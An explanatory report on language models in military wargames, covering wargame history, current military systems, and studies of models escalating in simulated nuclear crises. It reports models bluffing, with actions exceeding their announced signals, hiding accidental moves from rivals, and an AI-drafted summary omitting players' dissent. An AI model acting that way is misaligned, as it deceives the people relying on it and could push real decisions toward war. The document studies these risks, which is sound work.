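# AI in military wargames and its influence on decisions about war and peace

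## Wargames, and the places where AI enters them

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions and face the consequences, without real forces. Armed forces, ministries and research institutes use wargames to train officers, think through possible crises and test plans before anyone depends on them. The modern form began in Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, a father and son named von Reisswitz, devised a map game with rules for movement and combat, and the Prussian General Staff adopted it. For most of the two centuries since then, people made nearly all the judgements, and computers at most calculated the results of combat. Since about 2023, militaries have begun to hand some of those judgements to AI, mostly to language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in text.

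NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as an activity in which players make decisions, face resistance (from an opponent, scarce resources or poor information), and then learn the consequences and must respond. The decisions must be made by people. If an automated system makes them, the command's staff call the activity computer-assisted analysis, not a wargame. That rule seems to leave plenty of room for AI in a game, as long as people still make the decisions on at least one side.

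A professional game often lasts a few days. A design team writes the scenario, which sets out the place, the forces, the recent history and the event that starts the crisis. The players divide into a Blue team, which plays their own side, and a Red team, which plays the adversary, a convention that goes back to the coloured blocks of the Prussian game. Each turn represents a period that may be as short as an hour or as long as a month. The teams discuss their position and write orders, and an umpire decides what happens. This step, called adjudication, can be based on fixed rules, dice, a computer model or expert judgement. In a matrix game, it is based on the players' arguments about what would plausibly follow. After the last turn, the players explain their choices in a debrief.

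In 1966, Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College divided wargames into those that give commanders experience in making decisions and those that give them information for making decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) still follows this distinction. Training games provide experience. Among the games played for information, exploratory games bring experts together over a problem that nobody has worked through, to find out which questions matter to the sponsor. One run may be enough for that, but testing a hypothesis takes many more. League and Dawson, in War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe games that work like scientific experiments, in which designers control the variables and play often enough to measure an effect. They call these games "analytic", but NATO uses that word for any game played for information, so "experimental wargame"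 is a clearer name. Most of the games they have reviewed that claim to meet this experimental standard fall short of it, with few runs and loose controls, largely because they lack resources.

The harm a flaw in a game's AI would do depends on the game's purpose. A trainee who plays against an unrealistic AI opponent may pick up bad habits. In an exploratory game, the harm is harder to see because it consists of questions nobody thought to ask. In an experiment, researchers can at least compare games played with and without the AI.

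### The escalation ladder

Games about war and peace usually focus on escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, including threats and preparations. Researchers compare moves using an escalation ladder, which ranks them from concession or protest up to all-out nuclear war. The best-known ladder, from the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's book *On Escalation* (1965), has 44 rungs. Rung 2 is political, economic and diplomatic gestures, rung 5 is a show of force, rung 8 is harassing acts of violence, rung 12 is large conventional war, and rung 21 is a local nuclear war fought to set an example. Rung 44 is "spasm or insensate war", fought without any restraint.

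Kahn also marked thresholds between groups of rungs, including one between crises without open nuclear use and those with it. He thought states could skip rungs. His order is open to dispute, since he put a "peaceful" worldwide blockade at rung 20, above "barely nuclear war" at rung 15. A score on a ladder is somebody's judgement of severity expressed as a number, and another researcher could reasonably rank the same moves differently.

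### One turn of a naval crisis

Suppose a wargame involves two invented states, Red and Blue. Red claims the right to inspect ships in a strait. Blue keeps a garrison on an island beyond the strait and supplies it by sea. Six people play Blue's cabinet. They are on the third turn, which represents 24 hours.

At the start of a wargame turn, the control staff might hand the Blue team half a page of news: Red's coastguard has boarded a Blue tanker, the crew do not answer the radio, and a Red submarine has left port. A language model may have written that page, and may also have written the whole scenario beforehand. The news could just as easily have been that the crew were safe and the submarine was in dock. Details like these push Blue towards some responses before any player has spoken, and the players never see the drafts in which events went differently.

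Blue now has to decide what to do, and the navy chief consults an AI adviser, a system that gives assessments, forecasts or recommendations while people make the decision. It returns three options: a diplomatic protest, a frigate to escort the next convoy, or a boarding party to retake the tanker. It also forecasts that Red will "probably" back down if Blue sends the frigate. The cabinet debates only those three options. Nobody proposes asking a neutral state to inspect the cargo, though somebody might have without the list. The players must also decide how much weight to give the forecast. They may follow the system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, an error that psychologists call automation bias. They may also reject advice that is at least as good as a human's, which is called algorithm aversion. In the end Blue sends the frigate as a show of force.

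If a language model plays Red, it might reply by ordering two patrol ships to block the frigate and issuing a statement that leaves room for talks. Blue's players cannot know whether human officers from the state that Red represents would have done the same, but they will leave the game with an impression of how such an adversary behaves. If Blue's players know that, in the scenario, Red's commanders rely on AI, they may interpret the patrol ships differently, as a machine's decision that no person considered.

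Both sets of orders then go to the umpire. A rule book might give a one-in-six chance of collision. A retired captain might judge that the ships would turn away at the last moment. An AI umpire writes that the hulls touch, a Red vessel catches fire and four of its sailors are missing. Although neither team ordered this escalation, the crisis is now near rung 9 of Kahn's ladder, "dramatic military confrontations".

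After the game, a language model transcribes the discussion, sorts the remarks and drafts the report. If two of Blue's six players opposed sending a frigate, but the draft records only that "Blue judged that a show of force would deter Red", it omits their dissent, and the minister who paid for the game reads a firmer conclusion than the players reached.

One model can be used for several of these roles at once. If it writes the scenario, plays Red and rules on the outcome, the same mistaken assumption about Red can affect all three, and fewer people have a chance to notice it.

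### Menus, free text and the umpire's latitude

How much of this work a machine can do depends on the format of the game. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and sorted games by how much freedom they give players and adjudicators. Players either choose from a menu or script, or propose anything they can put into words. Adjudicators either apply set rules and tables, or use judgement. Earlier writers had placed games on a single scale from "analytical" to "creative", but Matlin and colleagues used two scales because a game can allow one kind of freedom without the other. In free Kriegsspiel, a nineteenth-century variant of the Prussian game, players could only move army pieces on a map, but the umpire decided the results using his own judgement. In the board game Diplomacy, players bargain in ordinary language,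 and fixed rules then resolve their orders.

| | Umpire applies fixed rules | Umpire uses judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Players choose from a menu** | Chess, Go, StarCraft, the original Kriegsspiel | Free Kriegsspiel, early US Navy fleet exercises |
| **Players write freely** | Diplomacy with negotiation | Seminar games, matrix games, Model United Nations |

Older kinds of AI do well where moves and rules are both fixed. Search programs look ahead through the legal moves, and reinforcement learning improves a program by trial and error against a score. Both need a list of what a player may do and a way to tell who is winning, and Blue's cabinet in the strait had neither. An order such as "let the tanker's owners bargain for the crew while the frigate waits outside" isn't on any list of moves, and no table gives its result. Until recently only a person could read that order and answer with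 a plausible consequence. Hogan and Brennen, in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), argued that language models make it possible to automate qualitative games like this one, which people had continued to run while computers took over quantitative games. Matlin and colleagues found that research has since shifted sharply towards games with free-form moves, and they credit language models for the shift.

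The freedom that makes these games useful also makes errors harder to catch. Somebody would notice if a chess program played an illegal move, but players in a seminar game have no rule to check a ruling against, and a bad ruling from an AI can still be fluently written. Matlin and colleagues warn that AI in free-form games can introduce bias, inconsistency or inappropriate escalation, and that the danger grows when AI both plays and adjudicates. They also describe free-form games that mix people with AI as notably underexplored. Military colleges and intelligence agencies have nonetheless started to run such games.

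### Why militaries want AI in games

*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, by Jensen, Atalan and Tadross for the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of a typical analytical game at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Tadross worked for Scale AI, a company with a federal business in AI, and so had a stake in the argument. Good players are also scarce, because generals and senior officials can rarely spare a day, and Chinese or Russian nationals with ties to their governments are even harder to bring in. The paper argues that a language model adapted to suitable texts could stand in for them. It also criticizes designers for spending long hours building one worst-case opening, so that "all roads lead to war". With AI, it argues, the same team could write several openings and see whether the players' decisions change.

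Preparation is slow as well. Thomas Lawhead, a senior US Air Force official, told a conference in January 2026 that working out the Red and Blue sides of a game had generally taken six months to a year (Heckmann 2026). Briefing slides in the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* give 12 to 18 months for a whole game of the older type. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a practitioner's essay, puts most weight on the number of runs. Games with human players usually allow one or two, whereas AI players can go through a scenario thousands of times, with different starting conditions and dice rolls, before any human plays it.

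The savings in cost and preparation are plausible, but it is not obvious what thousands of runs measure. Panda and Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, object that language models playing wargames yield data about language models, not about the human behaviour that wargames exist to study. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model able to mirror human decisions would capture how strange people are. Both objections apply to replacing human players with AI. They apply much less to AI that drafts a scenario or advises a human team, because there is still human judgement to study, although the AI influences it. A human-centred wargame is one designed to draw out, train or study the judgement of its human players.

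### What is in use in late 2026

The largest documented case is WarMatrix, a US Air Force system that links existing combat models and data with AI. It was first used operationally in a two-week game that ended on March 27, 2026, with more than 150 participants, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026). Players completed more than six moves of 24 hours each, and the game produced material for the Secretary and the Chief of Staff of the Air Force. The service describes human judgement as central to planning and adjudication. At the end of 2025, the Air Force was looking for simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time, according to C4ISRNET's *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (2026).

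According to the Air Force's slides, WarMatrix uses a physics-based simulation, rather than a chatbot, to determine the results of engagements. Language models help with research, planning and analysis. The Air Force plans to add AI-generated courses of action and a mode in which a user plays against AI. It also claims a 70 to 80 per cent cut in development time, but the slides don't show how it calculated the figure.

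Military schools work closer to the free-form end. The US Army War College has used language models to speed up adjudication in seminars modelled on free Kriegsspiel, according to its online journal War Room (2026). The Army's staff college ran an AI wargaming experiment in 2025. At the U.S. Naval War College, two students built an AI tool meant to show commanders their possible moves and countermoves. Intelligence officers have also played games with AI. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal, describes games, beginning in April 2025, in which people played alongside or against characters voiced by a language model. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a large defence research centre, is building software to automate much of the work of designing and running games, according to its *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025).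 NATO's trials include an experiment at its Joint Warfare Centre and a game set in the Arctic.

An AI opponent may soon affect which officers become generals and admirals. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced a new evaluation for officers seeking their first star. In some versions an AI-powered adversary will respond to the officer's moves, according to internal plans obtained by Fox News and cited in Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026). The Pentagon had not confirmed those details at the time. The first round runs from February to June 2027, and officials have yet to decide how much the results will count. NATO Allied Command Transformation considers it essential that wargame players can fail safely, because people who fear judgement avoid bold choices or refuse to choose at all. Using a wargame to assess officers for promotion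 makes safe failure harder. It also gives them a reason to learn what beats the software, whether or not it would work against a human enemy.

### Games and real planning

Militaries also use AI outside games, in what they call decision-support systems, software that informs a human decision without making it. Much of the news about military AI is about these systems or ordinary office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini that the department had cleared for controlled unclassified information. Grok and ChatGPT followed (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) reported that more than 1.6 million personnel used the platform in its first six months. That figure doesn't measure how many wargames involve AI, but it suggests that many future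 players will already be in the habit of asking a chatbot.

The Pentagon is also bringing the models closer to operations. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", as reported in SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier for the Dept. of War*. US forces had already used Claude during the January 2026 raid against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but said such systems already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

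American joint doctrine makes wargaming a step in real planning, according to a Small Wars Journal article on the Army staff college's experiment. A staff plays a draft plan against the enemy's likely responses before a commander approves it. WarMatrix is designed for both wargames and real planning. The Air Force gives a single figure for the time the system saves in "wargame/OPLAN" development (an OPLAN is an operation plan), and its diagram of the system's uses ranges from students to real-time operations. An officer could therefore learn in a classroom game how far to trust the software, then rely on it to prepare an actual deployment.

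## How AI models handle simulated crises, and why they escalate

A language model's tendencies can affect a wargame whether it plays Red, advises Blue or rules on a collision. If it chooses force too readily, the players will see more force in the enemy's moves, the options they read or the news that opens each turn. Researchers have looked for such tendencies mostly by having models play every side, without people. In most of these experiments the models escalated, in a few runs as far as all-out nuclear war. But the best-known figures are easy to misread, and the design of the games may explain as much of the escalation as the models do.

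### Eight nations, fourteen days

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the wargame that later researchers copied or argued with. Eight invented nations, named after colours, interacted over 14 simulated days, and a single language model played all eight. Each day, for each nation, the model read a briefing, wrote private reasoning, and chose up to three moves from a menu of 27. It could also send any number of messages. The moves ranged from disarmament and trade talks, through blockades and cyberattacks, to a full nuclear attack. A second model summarised the consequences for the next day's briefing. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences, and did not mention that this was a simulation.

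To measure escalation, the team sorted the moves into six levels of severity and gave each move a score of 2^x − 4, where x is its level. De-escalation scores −2, keeping the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60. The gap between levels doubles each time, and one nuclear strike counts as much as 15 acts of posturing. A nation's daily score is the sum of the scores for its moves.

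Five models played ten runs of each of three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a "neutral" start with no trigger event. All five escalated early, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree by the end. They kept building up their armed forces, although they had the option to disarm. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never ordered a nuclear strike, and such strikes made up about 0.2 per cent or less of the moves by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. They made up about 7 per cent of the moves by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

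### Experts and simulated teams in the Taiwan Strait

No people played that game, so its scores can't be compared with human ones. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of people and models in the same crisis. The people were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, who advised the US president in a scenario set in 2026, after a large number of small Chinese militia vessels confronted a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and that China was either escalating or holding back. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same two moves. In each game, one model simulated a team of six and its discussion, and the researchers ran 80 games for each set-up.

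The models and experts agreed on a good deal. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9. Both the experts and the models changed their advice when China's behaviour changed. The experts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not change it in response to the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training.

The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and less aggressive in others. All three were keener than the experts on the rule "hold fire unless fired upon", which rules out a first strike. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also keener to let the AI weapon do the targeting, and after the misfire all three models wanted to increase domestic arms production. When the researchers asked for a decision straight away, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts, and they reached the experts' level only after a simulated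 discussion. With longer discussions, GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts. Later writers have sometimes summarised these results as a finding that models are more aggressive than people, which is too simple.

The models did much worse at reproducing the differences between people. Simulated players made short statements and almost never disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". When the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices did not change significantly, so a designer could not rely on one of these models to represent a cautious minister. The models also seemed less likely than the experts to sustain restraint. Among teams that had de-escalated in the first move, expert teams acted aggressively in the second 65 per cent of the time, against 73 to 86 per cent for the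 models, though for GPT-4 the gap is within the margin of error.

### A nuclear tournament

Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer ones in an openly nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. The two states in the game resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more warheads and better technology but a weaker army, while the other has a leader whom the briefing describes as unpredictable and willing to take risks, along with the bigger army.

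Every turn has three steps. In the reflection step, the model assesses the situation, its rival's honesty and its own skill at forecasting. It then forecasts the rival's next move and states its confidence. In the decision step, it issues a signal, a public declaration of what it intends to do, and picks an action, which may differ from the signal. It must also explain how the action fits the forecast. Both sides act at the same time, and neither sees the other's signal until the turn is over.

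The models choose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. They see a description of each option but not the score Payne assigns it, which ranges from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for returning to the starting positions, to 1000 for all-out nuclear war. After each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gains disputed territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A lead of five points wins the game outright.

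Payne measured bluffing by comparing what each model signalled with what it then did. GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. Claude's signals were accurate 84 per cent of the time for minor moves, but for moves scored between 200 and 500, the range where nuclear threats begin, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. Its rivals were given a record of these mismatches but did not adjust. Rivals backed down to a lower rung of the escalation ladder after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions.

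The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given rung or went higher.

| | Nuclear signalling (125) | Limited nuclear use (450) | Strategic threat (850) | All-out nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These rates are per model. Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself, so a single game changes a rate by about seven percentage points. The 95 per cent figure reported in the news is the share of games, 20 out of 21, in which at least one side reached rung 450. It is higher than the rate for any one model because a game counts if either side reaches that rung.

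Payne gives two figures of 95 per cent that are easy to confuse. One is the share of games with tactical nuclear use. The other is for something much milder, the share in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) has the signalling figure in its title and quotes Payne on tactical nuclear use further down.

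The figure for nuclear use is also flawed because it covers every rung from 450 up, including two that describe threats. Rung 850 means targeting major cities and demanding surrender, and rung 950 means preparing a strategic strike as a last warning. A player who jumped from conventional fighting to rung 850 would be counted as having used a tactical nuclear weapon. Payne's rules give such a threat less weight if nobody has yet used a nuclear weapon, and Payne reports three such cases. If each came from a different game in which nobody later used one, actual use falls to 17 games in 21, or 81 per cent. That rate is still very high, but 95 per cent is better read as an upper limit.

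#### Accidents and concessions

Any move at the level of nuclear signalling or above carries a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, in which the software replaces it with a move one to three rungs higher. Only the player who made the move learns that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that a move had been unintended, and rivals treated the accidents as deliberate.

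The accident rule also caused two of the three all-out wars. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about a first strike. GPT-5.2 chose rung 950 in one game and rung 725, a campaign of several tactical strikes, in another. Accidents raised both moves to all-out war (1000), so the 14 per cent in GPT-5.2's row is entirely accidental. Some of the crossings at rung 450 may also be accidental, because the table records moves after accidents and a slip of one rung turns a nuclear threat (350) into nuclear use.

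The eight lowest rungs of the ladder are concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model used any of them in 21 games. The most conciliatory move was a return to the starting positions, which the models chose 45 times, or 6.9 per cent of the time. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

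The escalation may have a more mundane cause in the game's rules. The side higher on the escalation ladder gains territory, so a side that concedes loses ground in the same turn unless its rival concedes at least as much. One of the eight options is to propose a ceasefire, but a game can end only through conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or the turn limit. A player who understood this scoring would rarely concede, whatever it thought about nuclear war. Real governments also fear looking weak, but unlike the players, they can end a conflict by signing a treaty.

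OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Payne expected this, proposed tracking behaviour across model generations as a next step, and reported that some of the follow-up work had begun.

### What a game without people can show

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, call it a category error to treat such tournaments as wargaming, because they produce data about models, not people. They think much of a wargame's value lies in how players reach a decision and what they say about it in the debrief. Payne would probably agree in part, since he has described the work as a study of "machine psychology".

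In a reply in War on the Rocks, League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, accept the point but would still call such games wargames. They expect teams of people and AI to make more of the decisions, so they want to widen the definition from the study of human cognition to that of "decision-maker cognition".

The tournament had no human players to compare the models with, which matters more than the dispute over the word to somebody who needs data about a model before putting it into a human game. Experts might have escalated just as far under rules that award territory for escalation, and League and Dawson point out that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action too. Lamparth and colleagues cite some older evidence of a real difference, a study by Emery (2021) of early American military games in which replacing human players with computer models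 led to more nuclear use. But those computer models were not language models, and in the Taiwan Strait game, where people and language models faced the same choices, the gap was much smaller than one would expect from Payne's numbers.

The model's role also differs. In these experiments it runs a state and nobody can overrule it, while in a human game it may only advise players, who may not listen. A tendency that appears in the experiments could be weaker in a human game, or could take another form, such as a list of options that includes no mild ones.

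### Deadlines

In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Nine of the tournament's games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached rung 450 in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. The median of the highest rung it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mineral rights, which it was losing, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and ordered a tactical strike.

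The word "all" calls for the same caution as the 95 per cent figure. In four of the eight deadline games, GPT-5.2's highest rung was 850 or 950, both of which are threats. It may have used weapons at a lower rung in those games, but the highest rung alone doesn't show whether it did.

Deadlines had a large effect only on GPT-5.2. The average level of its actions rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one, close to the other two models' averages. Claude's went from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180.

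The design also cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the content of the scenarios, as Payne acknowledges. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while three of the four deadline scenarios raise the stakes or nuclear tensions in other ways. In one, the briefing says that whoever strikes first will probably survive and that success requires "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat means the end of the regime, and the briefing adds that all options must be considered despite the nuclear taboo. A third puts both sides' nuclear forces close together in the disputed area.

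Two details still support the deadline as the explanation. The contest over minerals contains no threat to national survival or hint about nuclear weapons, yet GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one such game and 725 in the other. Payne also reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when it was briefed that survival depended on striking first. A proper test would run the same scenario with and without a final turn. Until someone runs that test, a designer who writes "you have 12 hours" into a scenario should assume that the phrase may affect the AI's advice as well as the players' mood.

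### What the models have read, and how companies train them

Panda and Reddie look for the cause in the text that models learn from. The published literature on nuclear strategy, including the work of Kahn and the economist Thomas Schelling, deals at length with threats, commitment and resolve. It contains much less on how to keep a conventional war from going nuclear, how to stop after a few nuclear strikes, or how to live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on the other side believing their threats. Officials express their doubts in private, and those conversations probably never reach the training text. A model trained only on the public statements would overestimate how willing leaders are to use nuclear weapons.

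Rivera and colleagues had proposed a shorter version of this in 2024 and said that it needed testing. League and Dawson's Napoleonic games provide some support. France invaded Russia in 1812 in every game, regardless of what had happened earlier. The model seemed to be reproducing history, and models could presumably reproduce Schelling's writing in the same way.

Training text may make escalation possible, but it can't explain why some models escalate and others don't, because companies train their models on much the same books and websites. In Payne's alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached rung 850 within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the same scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in the full 40 turns, even though one side was slowly losing territory.

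Part of that difference may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. Payne suggests that raters reward peaceful language, and that GPT-5.2 therefore learned to prefer restraint until it faces certain defeat. Even then, it described its nuclear strikes as strictly limited to military targets. Panda and Reddie report this hypothesis in reverse, as a claim that human feedback makes models more likely to escalate. Payne cannot see OpenAI's training process and says that other explanations are possible.

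GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, launched far more nuclear strikes than GPT-4. That seems to support this view, but the model's private reasoning gives grounds for some caution. Rivera and colleagues print examples in which it wrote nonsense syllables or the opening text of *Star Wars* before choosing its moves, and one in which it ordered a full nuclear attack after writing that it only wanted peace in the world. A model in that state is more confused about the game than hawkish. The later training made GPT-4 coherent as well as careful, and the experiment can't show which of the two led it to launch fewer nuclear strikes.

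### Goals and menus

League and Dawson suspect that models escalate because of how the games are set up. They created a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute, let models play both sides, and expected to see the escalation that Rivera's team and Payne had found. With no assigned goals, the two states avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The models again found ways out of the crisis short of war, this time without nuclear demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models went to nuclear war.

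This result is striking, but each version had only a few runs. The set-up also differed from Payne's in two ways. The players had no assigned goals in the first two versions, and in all three they wrote their moves freely, whereas Payne's models picked from a menu. A menu might matter because it presents a nuclear strike to the model on every turn as one option among many. League and Dawson say they don't know which change made the difference. To find out, they propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of one model, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately. This experiment would be cheap to run and would settle more than another tournament would.

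In an older study, Rivera and colleagues gave their nations goals even in the "neutral" opening. One nation, Orange, wanted to expand to its historic borders "by all available means" and had an aggression rating of ten out of ten. When the researchers removed the goals and ran the neutral opening again with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, the average escalation scores did not change significantly, which counts against League and Dawson. The share of violent and nuclear moves did fall significantly, but only for GPT-3.5. The other two models had made no more than a handful of such moves to begin with, so their shares could hardly have fallen. The result fits the idea that goals matter most for the worst outcomes. The menu stayed in place throughout, which may explain why the milder escalation continued.

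Payne's games also include goals. One side is always the aggressor, with instructions to press its advantage, and the scenarios describe the consequences of losing. These instructions and descriptions influenced the models' decisions. In a game against itself, Claude justified threatening a strategic nuclear strike by citing its role as the aggressor and the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again". It was doing what its instructions implied, as a staff officer would want.

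The structure of a game clearly pushes models to escalate. It can't be the only cause, because different models escalated to very different levels in Payne's alliance scenario under the same rules and briefing. It seems most likely that goals, menus of actions and deadlines create the pressure to escalate, and that a model's training determines how much pressure it takes. League and Dawson warn against trying to settle the question by repetition. Running one model a thousand times measures its behaviour in that game more precisely but doesn't remove any bias the runs share.

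### Changing the model, the settings or the prompt

If both the model and the game affect escalation, a designer can change either, and the model is the simplest place to start. Jensen and colleagues at CSIS built the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark to compare models outside a full game. It has 400 short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which summarises the benchmark, reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The seven models tested were most aggressive when acting for the United States or the United Kingdom. If this carries over to wargames, an AI adviser would be most aggressive when working for an American or British Blue team.

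Elbaum and Panter wanted to know what a user without technical skills could do. They used the neutral opening of Rivera's game, had a small open model, Mistral-7B, play all eight nations, and ran the game ten times for each change they tried. One change was to the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model at a low temperature nearly always picks the most likely next word, and it picks less likely words more often as the temperature rises. Another change was to add fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words.

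| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | (not given) | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

When the models were instructed to think about de-escalation, nuclear strikes fell from an average of 0.08 per nation in each run to zero. A 50-word summary of the research had much less effect. This is weak evidence against the training-text explanation. If the models escalated because they had read too little about restraint, the summary might have helped more, although 50 words can convey only a little of that research.

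Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too weak to support this. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because it is small and has little safety training, and they expected it to escalate faster than the models in the original study. Its starting score of 6.37 is below the 9.78 that Rivera's team recorded for GPT-4 in the same opening, and far below GPT-3.5's 20.87. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the test was easier than they intended. Scores also rose over the 14 days under every change they tried. The experiment did not measure whether the nations achieved anything, so a nation that gave up all its aims would look like a success.

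A low temperature makes a model more consistent and removes some rare and extreme choices, but if the model's most likely answer is to escalate, it will do so more reliably. Jensen and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model in their benchmark and still found large differences between them. Consistency may not even be desirable in a wargame, because players can easily learn to predict a Red team that always makes the same move.

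Instructions can also backfire. In the Taiwan Strait game, Lamparth and colleagues ran the models with and without the president's three priorities: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. With the priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to choose "hold fire unless fired upon". The models presumably gave most weight to the first priority, as instructed, and treated shooting sooner as the way to protect the crew. Designers can't assume that adding "avoid escalation" to a list of orders will make a model more careful, so they have to run the game to find out.

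Designers of AI opponents also have to decide how restrained the adversary should be. An instruction to look for de-escalation suits an adviser better than an opponent. If an AI Red team has orders to calm things down, Blue's players may learn that a show of force is safe, which could be as dangerous as the opposite lesson. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game with NATO defence attachés in which the designers wrote limits on escalation into an AI-run Russia.

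## How an AI adviser shapes the options players consider

Players can see an AI adviser's recommendation and argue with it, but they are less likely to question the list of options behind it. They can reject the recommended option and still end up choosing another from the adviser's list. Writing that list means choosing which courses of action to include, how to order and word them, and which risks to express as numbers. Colleagues can ask a staff officer about these choices, but when a language model produces the list in a few seconds, the team may start its discussion without noticing what is missing.

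### Two lists for one crisis

Suppose the Blue cabinet reaches its fourth turn in the strait scenario. The collision has left four Red sailors missing, and each government blames the other's captain. Two more Red patrol ships are six hours away, and Blue's island garrison has food for nine days. The cabinet asks its AI adviser for options. The two lists below are invented, and both fit these facts.

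| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | Keep the frigate where it is and warn Red's ships to stay five miles away. 70% chance that Red complies. | Propose a joint search for the missing sailors, with both sides' warships moving back ten miles to make room for rescuers. 60% chance that Red accepts. |
| **Second** | Send a second frigate. 75% chance that Red holds back. | Keep the frigate where it is and warn Red's ships to stay five miles away. 30% chance of a second clash. |
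| **Third** | Withdraw the frigate. Red would probably see this as weakness. | Withdraw the frigate without conditions. The garrison has food for nine days. |

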